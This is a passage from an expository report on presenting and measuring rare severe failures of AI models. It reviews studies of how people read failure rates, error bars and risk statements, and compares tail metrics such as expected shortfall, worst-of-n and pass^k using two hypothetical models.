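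In the "1 in" form, a larger number means a smaller risk, so readers can easily rank two models the wrong way round. A fixed denominator avoids this problem because a larger number always means a larger risk, but with a denominator of 10,000 the smallest rate becomes an awkward fraction. Percentages also have a fixed denominator, but they are hard to read when they begin with several zeros. Researchers disagree about whether frequencies are generally easier to understand than percentages, so the main practical reason to use a common denominator is that it makes rates easier to compare.

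Words are the least precise option. Under the medicine convention, "rare" covers only rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so it applies to none of the three rates in the table. AI developers have no comparable convention, so a reader who sees a model's severe failures described as "rare" cannot tell whether they occur once in 50 runs or once in 10 million.

Writers also have to choose whether to report the success rate or the failure rate. "98% correct" and "2% incorrect" describe the same record, but the second draws attention to the errors. In one experiment on medical decisions, participants who saw an AI's risk of error became less inclined to follow its incorrect suggestions than those who saw its accuracy. This is a reason to state the failure rate directly in a report meant to make readers cautious about severe failures.

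The choice of unit can matter more than any of these differences in wording. If failures are independent, a 0.2% chance of failure per run is about a 2% chance of at least one failure in a ten-run job, and readers who see only the per-run figure have to calculate this themselves.

### What one visible failure changes

Readers rarely have only a failure rate to go on, because they may also have seen the model make mistakes or read about them. In the diagram experiment from the previous section (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*), participants saw one, three or five errors in ten attempts, then a summary with the error percentage. They then bid for the right to use the tool on new tasks, for which a correct diagram earned 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

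These bids changed less than the error rates did. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and who cared only about average earnings, would value each attempt at 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the group. That value fell by 20 cents between the groups with the fewest and most errors, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Even the group with one error in ten bid far below 45 cents, which is consistent with people giving small failure rates too much weight. But participants had to write their own prompts, so low bids could also reflect doubts about their own skill or a dislike of the effort.

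When people see an AI make an error, their trust also depends on more than its accuracy. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 participants 14 images each. Except in the control groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. The team varied whether this false alarm was mild or severe, when it occurred, and whether participants acted as military operators or social media moderators. Every group that saw an error saw the same accuracy, 13 out of 14, yet trust depended on the error's severity and timing. The order of the results could influence opinions especially in the lower-risk social media setting.

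This suggests that people can respond to severity when they see the error itself, whereas Holzmeister and colleagues found that the worst loss predicted risk ratings less well than the frequency of losses. The evidence is modest, though, because each of the 16 experimental conditions had only about 23 people, and a severe false alarm differs from a dangerous image that the AI misses. Freel and colleagues also review earlier work with conflicting results. In one study, a robot's failure damaged trust more at the end of a task than earlier on, while in another, severe errors did more damage at the beginning. People who used an automated engine monitor kept relying on it even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

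How reasonable an error seems can matter as much as its consequences. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) ran a field experiment with a chatbot that answers parenting questions. They collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated as equally useless, but in each pair one misunderstanding seemed more reasonable than the other. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is a more understandable mistake than recommending baby food.

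About 450 people saw the reasonable errors and about 450 saw the unreasonable ones. The unreasonable errors reduced participants' expectations of the chatbot by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable errors. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so a single strange answer was much weaker evidence of its overall quality than participants assumed.

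Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to what they call human projection, the assumption that tasks that are easy or hard for people are also easy or hard for an AI. In a separate experiment, they showed participants whether ChatGPT had solved a particular maths problem. A failure on a problem that people find easy lowered expectations more than a failure on a hard one. This would be sensible when judging a person, but how hard people found these problems did not predict which ones ChatGPT 3.5, the version they tested, would solve.

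Some participants kept making this mistake even after plenty of experience. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so it was best to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and other humanlike features, 34% of participants were still choosing it for both kinds by the end. That share fell to 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a neutral black box. Reports that describe an AI as if it were a person might therefore make its failures harder to interpret.

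The diagram experiment did not confirm that easy mistakes do more harm. Participants who saw errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw errors on complex diagrams bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Easy mistakes did reduce participants' general expectations of AI more than hard ones did. The paper suggests that the two error patterns were equally easy to learn, so participants could predict when the tool would fail even if its failures looked strange. If so, a report could limit the overreaction to a bizarre failure by describing the conditions in which it happens.

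A striking failure by one model may also affect opinions of other models. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises research in which people who saw one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated ones. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants who watched one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and the effect was stronger than in participants who watched people behave the same way. If readers generalise like this, a vivid account of model A's worst run would also lower their opinion of model B, even if model B never fails severely.

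Some people keep using AI after it fails them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, a small-business owner described a chatbot that said it would prepare an investor presentation but didn't, so she had to make it herself under a tight deadline. She kept using AI because it had helped her in more important ways, including helping her leave a religious cult. Such interviews can show why some people continue after a failure, but not how common this is.

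Reading about a failure may have less effect than seeing one. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave each of 960 people in the United States one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. About half of the participants read only a user's request, such as a host asking for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. The others also read how the chatbot failed, in this example by suggesting a cereal that contains nuts. Participants tended to name the same dangers for a given request whether or not they had read about the failure.

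The survey can't show whether reading an example makes failures seem more likely, because participants who read about a failure judged that one, while the others judged a failure they had thought of themselves. Each version also had only about 20 readers. Both groups mostly considered the failures likely, but they rated physical harm as less likely than other consequences. Li and colleagues point out that physical harm is also the least common consequence in publicly reported incidents, and that people may be more careful when the stakes are high. One participant had asked AI for recipes but would not do so for a guest with a nut allergy, because a mistake could be fatal.

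## How do error bars and stated loss probabilities change judgements?

Error bars around an average lead people to underestimate how much individual results vary and to overestimate how often the better option produces the better result. Showing the individual results reduces this mistake. When people read about an investment's risk in words, the wording can change their choices more than the size of the risk does. None of the experiments below tested whether people notice a severe failure that occurs in 1 of 50 runs.

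The experiments also measure three different outcomes: comprehension, risk ratings and decisions. Comprehension improves if people's estimates come closer to the true figures. Risk ratings show how dangerous something seems to people, and a change in them is an improvement only if the old ratings were wrong. Decisions improve if they serve people's goals better, which researchers can judge only if they know or set those goals.

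### Uncertainty about the average or variation in results

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared error bars that show how precisely researchers know an average with error bars that show how much individual results vary. In the first experiment, 2,351 online participants in the United States imagined sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent. Whoever slid it further would win 250 imaginary Ice Dollars. The standard boulder travelled 100 metres on average, and participants could rent a special one that averaged 104 metres. Both had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would beat the standard one only 57% of the time.

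About half the participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the averages, based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. These bars extend just under 1 metre on either side, so they are clearly separate. The other participants saw bars of 1.96 standard deviations, which contain about 95% of individual slides. These extend 30 metres on either side and overlap almost completely.

Participants who saw the confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars on average for the special boulder and expected to win 86% of the time. Those who saw the longer bars offered 50 and expected to win 67% of the time. A player who cared only about average winnings would pay 17.5 Ice Dollars, which is 250 × (0.57 − 0.50). Both groups therefore overestimated the special boulder, but the confidence intervals made the mistake much worse. Measured in standard deviations of the participants' own answers, the gap between the groups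 was 0.57 for the offers and 1.29 for the expected chance of winning. (These results exclude about a quarter of participants, who failed an attention check.)

Some participants also read a caption that described both kinds of interval, which reduced the gaps to 0.36 and 0.40. Adding a note about the standard deviation below a chart of confidence intervals may therefore not be enough to correct the impression the chart gives.

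The second experiment, with 1,830 participants in the analysis, added two displays. One showed the same confidence intervals on an axis long enough to show the individual slides. The other was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder. Participants also placed 100 balls along a distance scale to show the results they expected. The team used the placements to calculate the standard deviation each person expected.

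| Display | Average offer (17.5 would be fair) | Standard deviation people had in mind (truly 15.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals | 88 | About 11 |
| The same intervals on a longer axis | 70 | About 11 |
| Bars of 1.96 standard deviations | 52 | About 17.5 |
| Animated individual results | 49 | About 17.5 |

Participants estimated the averages well with all four displays, so the confidence intervals misled them only about the variation. The intervals also made people less sensitive to the size of the advantage. When Hofman and colleagues raised the special boulder's average to 116 metres, the true chance of winning rose 19 percentage points, from 57% to 76%. Estimates of that chance rose 10 points among people who saw the longer bars or the animation, but only 3 points among those who saw ordinary confidence intervals, many of whom already expected to win nearly every time.

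All the participants were laypeople. Hofman and colleagues suspect that scientists make the same mistake, but they did not test this. Training does not prevent every misreading of error bars. In one study they cite, researchers and graduate students endorsed, on average, more than half of a list of false statements about confidence intervals.

Readers of AI leaderboards could make the same mistake. Suppose two models average 90 and 91, and each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7. After 10,000 runs of each, the 95% confidence intervals extend only 0.14 points on either side of the averages and do not overlap. Yet if one run of each model were compared, the better model would score higher only about 54% of the time.

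Longer bars correct that impression, but they don't reveal rare severe failures. Model A scores 91 in 98% of its runs and 41 in the other 2%, while model B scores 83 in half its runs and 97 in the other half. Both have an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 7, so their bars of 1.96 standard deviations are identical.

An animation could reveal model A's failures, but only to people who watched long enough. At the experiment's speed of 2.5 frames per second, a score of 41 would appear every 20 seconds on average, and more than a third of people who watched for 20 seconds would not see one. A failure in 1 of 500 runs would appear about once every three minutes. Hofman and colleagues also removed frames in which a result fell outside the 95% range that the axis covered. This did little harm with bell-shaped results, but the same rule would remove all of model A's severe failures.

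### Better intervals around the average

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) argues that error bars of one standard error on either side of an average make AI results look too certain. These bars contain the true average only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume they almost certainly contain it. Arawjo recommends using 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as long, and labelling what the bars mean.

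Whether error bars show standard errors or 95% intervals matters when readers compare two models by checking whether their bars overlap. Suppose two equally long bars from independent measurements just touch. Two equally good models would show a gap in scores at least that large about 16% of the time if the bars show one standard error, but only about 0.6% of the time if they show 95% intervals. Readers who treat touching bars as a borderline case are therefore overconfident with standard errors and too cautious with 95% intervals. Arawjo accepts some excess caution because benchmarks measure ability imperfectly.

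Arawjo's advice is meant to help readers judge whether one model's average is really higher than another's. It need not conflict with Hofman and colleagues' finding that 95% confidence intervals were the least accurate of the four displays they tested, because they asked what would happen in a single attempt. They agree with Arawjo about bars of one standard error, which they did not test but expect to be even more misleading than 95% intervals.

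Arawjo also questions error bars themselves, drawing on *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, a 2014 study by Correll and Gleicher. According to his summary, bar charts with error bars cause two problems:

- People see values inside the solid bar as likelier than values outside it, even though the bar's body only connects the average to zero.
- People treat the end of an error bar as a cliff, with values on one side possible and values on the other side ruled out.

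Correll and Gleicher tested two alternatives to error bars. A gradient plot shows the 95% interval in solid colour, which fades outside the interval. A violin plot is wider where a value is more probable. Arawjo reports that people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, and that violin plots worked equally well. For AI evaluations, he proposes a gradient that fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and to 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval.

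Animations may work even better for some questions. In a 2015 study by Hullman and colleagues, people judged more accurately how often one option would beat another when they saw animated results than when they saw violin plots or error bars. Hofman and colleagues found that animations had no such advantage over error bars of 1.96 standard deviations. They suspect that their first question, about the standard boulder, prevented errors that people made in the earlier study.

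A better interval around the average still doesn't show a rare severe failure. After 400 runs of model A, even the 99.9% interval covers only about 88.8 to 91.2. Arawjo's gradient would therefore fade out almost 48 points above A's worst score, and model B's gradient would look the same.

If a test has few runs, the interval can be wrong because no rare failure occurred. Thirty runs of model A have a 55% chance of including no severe failure. Every score would then be 91, so the standard error would be zero and the usual formula would give an interval from 91 to 91, which excludes the true average of 90. Arawjo warns that this formula is unreliable for fewer than 30 runs or for scores that do not follow a bell curve.

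Violin plots can also show individual scores instead of uncertainty about the average. Model A's plot would then have a wide bulge at 91 and a sliver at 41, one forty-ninth as wide. This would show the failure, although readers might overlook such a thin sliver.

### What people take "variance" to mean

If a developer reported the standard deviation as a number, many readers would have to guess what it measures. Konovalova and Pachur (2021), in *The intuitive conceptualization and perception of variance*, showed 202 people ten numbers between 45 and 55 and asked what the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of such a set meant to them. The typical participant had a university degree but learned only basic statistics at school.

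Most people gave a meaningful answer, and eight said they did not know. But only about a fifth described distance from the average, which is closest to the statistical definition. People with more statistical education and better numeracy were more likely to give this answer.

These ideas of variance would lead to different conclusions about models A and B. The last two columns apply each idea to their scores.

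| What people described | Share of answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the numbers are from each other | 24.5% | 2 points on average | 7 points on average |
| How far the numbers are from the average | 20.2% | 2 points on average | 7 points on average |
| How many different numbers there are | 20.2% | 2 | 2 |
| The range from lowest to highest | 15.3% | 50 points | 14 points |

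Someone who judges variability by the typical distance from the mean would call B much more variable, but someone who judges it by the range would say the same of A. Both have the same statistical variance, which is based on squared distances.

The shares are approximate, partly because the instructions described variance as the degree to which numbers "differ from each other", which may have encouraged the most common answer. Konovalova and Pachur also left out about a fifth of the answers because two raters classified them differently. In later experiments, however, people's judgements of how much sets of numbers varied again depended on the range and the number of different values, as well as the statistical variance.

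### Showing the whole distribution

If a single number is ambiguous, a chart of the whole distribution might be clearer. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) tested such charts with 190 participants. Half were recruited online, and the other half were mainly students and researchers. Participants estimated the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then saw a machine-learning model's prediction for each one and could revise their estimate.

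McGrath and colleagues divided participants into five groups. One saw only the prediction. The others also saw a distribution of possible rents:

- a bell curve with a standard deviation of $80
- a bell curve with a standard deviation of $250
- a skewed curve with a long tail of high rents and a standard deviation of $250
- a curve with two separate peaks and a standard deviation of $250

The average was the same in every group, so the last three distributions differed only in shape, as models A and B do.

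Participants who saw a distribution finished $49 closer to the model's prediction, on average, than those who saw none. This held even for the two-peaked curve, where the prediction lay between the peaks and was an unlikely rent. The narrow bell curve brought people closest to the prediction, but the differences among the five groups fell just short of statistical significance, so the experiment provides no good evidence that shape alone changed how closely people followed the model.

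Expertise may affect how people respond to a distribution shown with a prediction. Among the 52 participants with a strong background in machine learning, those who saw the narrow bell curve moved furthest towards the prediction, while the wider and less regular distributions had about the same effect as no distribution. Participants with less experience showed no clear pattern. This could mean experts know when to discount a prediction, but only nine of them saw the narrow curve.

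The experiment measured agreement with the model, so it does not show whether the charts improved anyone's estimates, since moving closer to an uncertain prediction could be a mistake. The effect may also depend on the display. McGrath and colleagues cite a later study by Leffrang and Müller (2021), in which people were less willing to follow forecasts of hospital bed use when the chart made the uncertainty more conspicuous. The long tail of the skewed curve contained unusually high rents, which do not resemble severe failures.

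### Nine ways to describe an investment's risk

Investment funds often describe risk in a sentence, such as "negative returns occur in 9 years out of 20". Bateman, Eckert and colleagues (2011), in *Financial competence, risk presentation and retirement portfolio preferences*, tested eight such sentences and one chart on 1,199 Australians with retirement accounts. Participants imagined putting all their retirement savings into one of three accounts:

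- The bank account paid a guaranteed 2% a year above inflation.
- The growth account held assets such as shares and property, and paid 4.5% on average.
- The mixed account was half bank and half growth, and paid 3.25% on average.

The growth account's returns had a standard deviation of 12%, 16%, 20% or 28%, but the average returns never changed. Each participant saw all four risk levels in three formats, one of which was always the chart. Their choices were hypothetical.

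The table shows how likely the typical participant was to choose each account at a standard deviation of 20%, according to the team's statistical model. The last column shows how many percentage points the growth account's share fell when the standard deviation rose from 12% to 28%.

| Description of the growth account | Bank | Mixed | Growth | Fall in growth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 chance of a return between −25% and 40% | 4% | 84% | 12% | 6 |
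| 1 in 10 chance of a return outside −25% and 40% | 7% | 82% | 11% | 5 |
| 1 in 20 chance of a return above 40% | 1% | 80% | 19% | 8 |
| 1 in 20 chance of a return below −25% | 57% | 40% | 3% | 3 |
| Positive returns in 11 years out of 20 | 28% | 58% | 14% | 9 |
| Negative returns in 9 years out of 20 | 12% | 79% | 9% | 5 |
| Returns above the bank account in 10 years out of 20 | 3% | 90% | 7% | 3 |
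| Returns below the bank account in 10 years out of 20 | 19% | 73% | 8% | 5 |
| Chart of the range that contains 9 in 10 returns | 2% | 77% | 21% | 9 |

With all nine formats, people became slightly more cautious as the risk rose. The growth account's share dropped by 3 to 9 percentage points, even though the standard deviation more than doubled. For example, the share dropped from 11% to 6% when the description stated how often returns fell below the bank account's. Changing the format at a fixed level of risk moved the growth account's share by up to 18 points and the bank account's by up to 56.

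Some formats convey different information, so some of the differences in choice are rational. But the first two sentences and the chart describe the same range, and the typical participant was about 10 points more likely to choose the growth account after seeing the chart. The two sentences about positive and negative returns are also equivalent. The positive version made people more likely to choose both the safest and the riskiest account, while the negative version made them more likely to choose the mixed one. The pattern reversed when the sentences described returns above and below the bank account's, so mentioning losses does not consistently make people cautious.

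Most strikingly, the sentence about a 1 in 20 chance of a return below −25% made the bank account the most popular choice. In the experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues, the size of the worst loss predicted risk ratings less well than the frequency of losses, but those participants had to find the worst loss in a histogram. People may react much more strongly when a sentence states it. However, the first sentence in the table also mentions −25%, and only 4% of the people who read it would choose the bank account. The large loss seems to have mattered only when no large gain appeared beside it.

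Presentation mattered most to people with weak numeracy. At the highest risk level, switching from the second sentence to the chart changed the three accounts' shares by an average of 20 points for the least numerate participants and 5 points for the most numerate. People with very poor basic financial knowledge hardly responded to the level of risk.

### Why Bateman and colleagues favour probability tails

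In a second analysis of the same experiment, *Risk Information and Retirement Investment Choices Under Prospect Theory*, Bateman, Lai and Stevens (2012) tried to find the format that caused the fewest errors. The best account depends on how a person feels about gains and losses, so they looked for contradictions rather than marking choices as right or wrong.

Their version of prospect theory rules out some combinations of choices. By their typical estimates, halving an investment reduces the value of the possible gains to about 78% and the pain of the possible losses to 56%. A person with this pattern can rank the mixed account best of the three but never worst, while someone with the opposite pattern can rank it worst but never best. Anyone who ranks it best in one choice and worst in another therefore contradicts the theory.

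Only 5.4% of participants did this with the sentence about the upper tail (a 1 in 20 chance of a return above some figure) and 7.0% with the sentence about the lower tail, compared with 12.5% for each of the sentences about positive and negative years. Australia's regulator recommended at the time that the number of negative years in 20 be stated, which Bateman, Lai and Stevens suggest may not be the best standard.

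They also estimated how much random error each format added when people valued the accounts. The lower-tail sentence added the least. The upper-tail sentence had produced the fewest contradictions, but it was among the worst for random error, along with the sentence about positive years and the chart. The researchers suspect that it made people too optimistic. Sentences about bad outcomes led to smaller errors than matching sentences about good outcomes, possibly because the prospect of a loss makes people think harder. The evidence therefore supports reporting the lower tail more than it supports reporting tails in general.

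Consistent rankings do not necessarily mean that people understood the information. In 57% of the rankings that followed the lower-tail sentence, the mixed account came second, and such rankings cannot contradict each other in the way the researchers counted. Some people may have been frightened into choosing the bank account every time.

Second, the researchers attribute the advantage to using probabilities rather than frequencies, but the sentences also differ in content. "A 1 in 20 chance of a return below −25%" gives both a probability and the size of a loss, whereas "negative returns in 9 years out of 20" gives only a frequency. That frequency changes little with risk. When the standard deviation rose from 12% to 28%, the number of negative years rose from 7 to 10, while the lower-tail figure fell from −14% to −34.5%. People may have made fewer errors with the lower-tail figure because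 it distinguished the risk levels more clearly.

A sentence about the lower tail also has to use a probability low enough for the cutoff to reflect rare failures. With the 1 in 20 used here, the cutoff would be 91 for model A and 83 for model B. A would look safer because its severe failures occur in only 1 of 50 runs and would not affect the cutoff.

### Better comprehension and better decisions

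Of these formats, only Hofman and colleagues' longer bars and animations clearly improved both comprehension and decisions. Their game had a known chance of winning and a fair price, so they could measure how far participants' responses were from each. According to Arawjo, gradient and violin plots improved comprehension. Bateman and colleagues found that the lower-tail sentence made investment choices more consistent, but they did not ask participants to estimate the risk. In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, showing distributions increased agreement with a model, but there was no evidence that it improved judgement.

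Risk ratings can also change separately from comprehension. Weber, Siebenmorgen and Weber (2005), in *Communicating Asset Risk*, showed people an investment's past returns either as a bar for each year or as a smooth curve. The format influenced both how risky the investment seemed and how much people expected its returns to vary, but in different ways. Only the biases in perceived risk affected how people invested. A chart that helps readers estimate variation may therefore leave their decisions unchanged if it doesn't change how risky the model seems.

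Better comprehension can lead people to take more risk. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) found that people who saw a presentation combining sampled outcomes with a graph remembered the probability of a loss more accurately and invested more in the risky option. For an investor this may be a better decision, because riskier investments usually pay more on average. But model A's average score is no higher than B's, so someone who becomes more willing to use A after learning how rarely it fails doesn't get better average performance in return.

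## Which measures describe the worst results?

The severe-failure rate measures how often a model fails badly, and expected shortfall measures how bad its worst results are on average. Both depend on a cutoff the evaluator chooses. For example, if model A scores 91 in 98% of its runs and 41 in the other 2%, while model B scores 83 in half its runs and 97 in the other half, both average 90, but a poorly chosen cutoff can make model A look safer than model B.

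### Severe-failure rates and percentiles

The severe-failure rate at a threshold t is P(score ≤ t), the probability that a run scores t or lower. At the first section's threshold of 50, A's rate is 2 per 100 runs, and it would be the same if A's failures scored 0 instead of 41. At a threshold of 40, A's rate would be zero, because its failures score above 40.

For a percentile, the evaluator instead chooses a share of runs and looks up the score. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the 5th percentile as the lowest score z for which P(score ≤ z) is at least 5%. This is the 1 in 20 cutoff from the previous section. It is 91 for A and 83 for B, and it misses A's severe failures. The 1st percentile is 41 for A and still 83 for B.

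A percentile also doesn't show how low the scores below it are. If 0.9% of A's runs scored 0 and 1.1% scored 41, its 1st percentile would still be 41.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall averages all the results within the worst share of runs. Many AI papers call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The worst 5% of A's runs consist of the 2% that score 41 and another 3% that score 91:

- Model A: (0.02 × 41 + 0.03 × 91) ÷ 0.05 = 3.55 ÷ 0.05 = 71
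- Model B: (0.05 × 83) ÷ 0.05 = 83

This follows the definition of Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, who count only as many of the results tied at the cutoff as they need to fill the chosen share. A common shortcut is to average every result at or below the percentile. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* gives this shortcut, and Abhishek and colleagues average every result at or above the percentile for harm scores, where higher is worse. The shortcut works when few results are tied at the cutoff, but it fails for model A. A's 5th percentile is 91, and all its runs score 91 or lower, so the shortcut returns A's overall average of 90. Because B's figure is 83, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that A's worst 5% of runs are better than B's.

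The table shows how the choice of share affects both measures.

| Worst share of runs | Percentile, A | Percentile, B | Expected shortfall, A | Expected shortfall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 83 | 41 | 83 |
| 5% | 91 | 83 | 71 | 83 |
| 10% | 91 | 83 | 81 | 83 |
| 20% | 91 | 83 | 86 | 83 |

Expected shortfall makes A look worse than B only if the share of worst results it averages is below 12.5%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses the worst 20% by default, which would favour A.

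Expected shortfall also mixes how often a model fails with how badly. A model that scored 91 in 96% of its runs and 66 in the other 4% would have the same average as A and the same expected shortfall of 71, although it never scores below 66. Bourigault and colleagues explain that when all the results below a model's best score fall within the worst share, expected shortfall rises and falls with the average, so it adds nothing to a comparison of models with the same best score. On a pass-or-fail test, for example, a model that passes 98% of its runs has an expected shortfall of 0.6 over the worst 5%, which can be calculated from the pass rate alone.

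In Abhishek and colleagues' results for eleven models, the rankings by expected shortfall and by average risk match except for two neighbours, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team recommends using expected shortfall to exclude models rather than to rank them, partly because the test could not reliably separate some neighbours. An organisation would set a limit and reject every model whose expected shortfall exceeds it, whatever the model's average risk. A limit of 4, for instance, would leave five of the eleven.

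### The worst of several runs

Another approach is to ask what a user will experience over several runs. Worst-of-n is the average of the lowest score in n runs. If failures are random, the formulas for the two models are:

- Model A: 91 − 50 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)
- Model B: 83 + 14 × 0.5ⁿ

| Number of runs | Worst-of-n, A | Worst-of-n, B | Chance that A has no severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 90% |
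| 10 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 82% |
| 50 | 59.2 | 83.0 | 36% |

Model A looks better than model B over five runs and worse over ten. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) plots a curve instead of relying on one value of n. Models answered 60 medical cases ten times each. For each n from one to ten, the researchers drew n answers to each case, took the lowest score, and averaged those scores across cases. Model A's curve would fall from 90 to about 82, while B's would fall faster at first and then level off at 83.

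Some evaluators report the lowest score in the whole test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* treats this as an estimate of the lowest performance to expect in deployment. But extra runs can lower the minimum and never raise it, so this measure tends to make models with fewer runs look better. Even with 100 runs, model A has a 13% chance of a minimum score of 91.

The last column of the table corresponds to pass^k, a measure from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. In *τ-bench*, success means completing the task, so pass^k treats harmless and catastrophic failures alike. Evaluators can instead count every run without a severe failure as a success. A's pass^k is then 0.98ᵏ, or about 36% for 50 runs, and B's is 100%.

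The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For A, this is 99.96% with two attempts. The measure is useful for programming, where developers can test several solutions and keep one that works, but less useful when a failed attempt does damage that a later one can't undo, such as deleting a database.

Evaluators have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the τ-bench estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. In one example, an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, so its estimated pass^8 is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (2026), which gives this example, interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80% and its runs are independent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about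 17%.

The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but it varies widely when k is close to n. Seven successes would have given 0%, nine would have given 20% and ten would have given 100%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, also gives a simpler formula, (c ÷ n)ᵏ, but its results are too high on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, ten runs and k = 8, the average is 29% instead of 17%. The practical solution is to make many more than k runs.

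These formulas also assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If an agent deletes a database in its third attempt, evaluators have to restore it before the fourth.

### Severity plotted against probability

An exceedance curve avoids the choice of a single threshold. For every level of severity, it plots the probability that a run is at least that bad. If severity is the number of points lost from 100, four points on the curves for A and B are:

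| Points lost | A: share of runs at least this bad | B: share of runs at least this bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 15 | 2% | 50% |
| 30 | 2% | 0% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% |

The area under each curve equals the model's average loss, which is 9 × 1 + 50 × 0.02 = 10 points for A and 3 × 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 10 points for B. But A's curve has a long, low tail that extends to 59 points, while B's stops at 17. A logarithmic probability axis makes such a tail easier to see, but the area under the curve then no longer equals the average loss.

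The curves cross, so neither model is better at every level of severity. Readers can see which model is better at each level, but they have to decide which levels matter to them. The far end of a measured curve is the least certain part, because it usually depends on very few runs.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities of this kind for twelve language models. One of its severity measures is the length of an answer, since a model that keeps generating text wastes computing power. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the estimates varied substantially with the method used to generate these strings. The paper therefore describes its results as a controlled comparison between models, not as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

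### From a rate per run to failures in deployment

If each use has a probability p of severe failure, the expected number of failures in n uses is n × p. If the uses are also independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 100,000:

| Uses | Expected severe failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

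The actual number varies around the expected one. In a million independent uses it would be between 4 and 17 about 98% of the time.

The calculation requires a failure rate for real use, which can differ greatly from the rate in a test. Suppose a test contains only requests for dangerous advice, and a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 of them. If 1 in 10,000 requests to a general chatbot is of this kind, 1 in 10 million of its answers is harmful. If the same model runs a service where 1 in 100 requests is of this kind, the rate is 1 in 100,000. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of adjustment in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They report that models with similar test results can differ about tenfold in deployment risk once evaluators allow for how common the relevant requests are.

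Yu and colleagues also suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do, and treating the failure rate in a test as the lowest plausible rate in deployment. That may suit a test of ordinary requests, but a test of only dangerous requests can greatly overstate the failure rate per use, as in the chatbot example.

Rabanser and colleagues raise the more basic objection that traditional reliability engineering assumes engineers know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will operate in. None of this is settled for AI agents, which may encounter any website, software tool or instruction. US aviation regulators can aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because aircraft have a defined function and defined operating conditions. The accuracy of a deployment figure for an AI agent depends on assumptions about what users will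 ask the agent to do.

### When failures cluster on certain inputs

Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it changes how they are spread across people and how much their total varies. Suppose that 10,000 people each use a model 100 times, and that the failure rate is again 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of failures is ten. If failures are independent, about ten people will experience one failure each. If the model instead always fails for 1 in 100,000 people, perhaps because of an unusual file format they use, and never fails for anyone else, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 people experiences a failure, and about a 10% chance that somebody experiences 100 of them.

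A shared cause can also make failures happen at the same time. If a news event leads thousands of people to ask a question that the model answers dangerously, the number of failures may jump within hours, even though the long-run rate looked acceptable.

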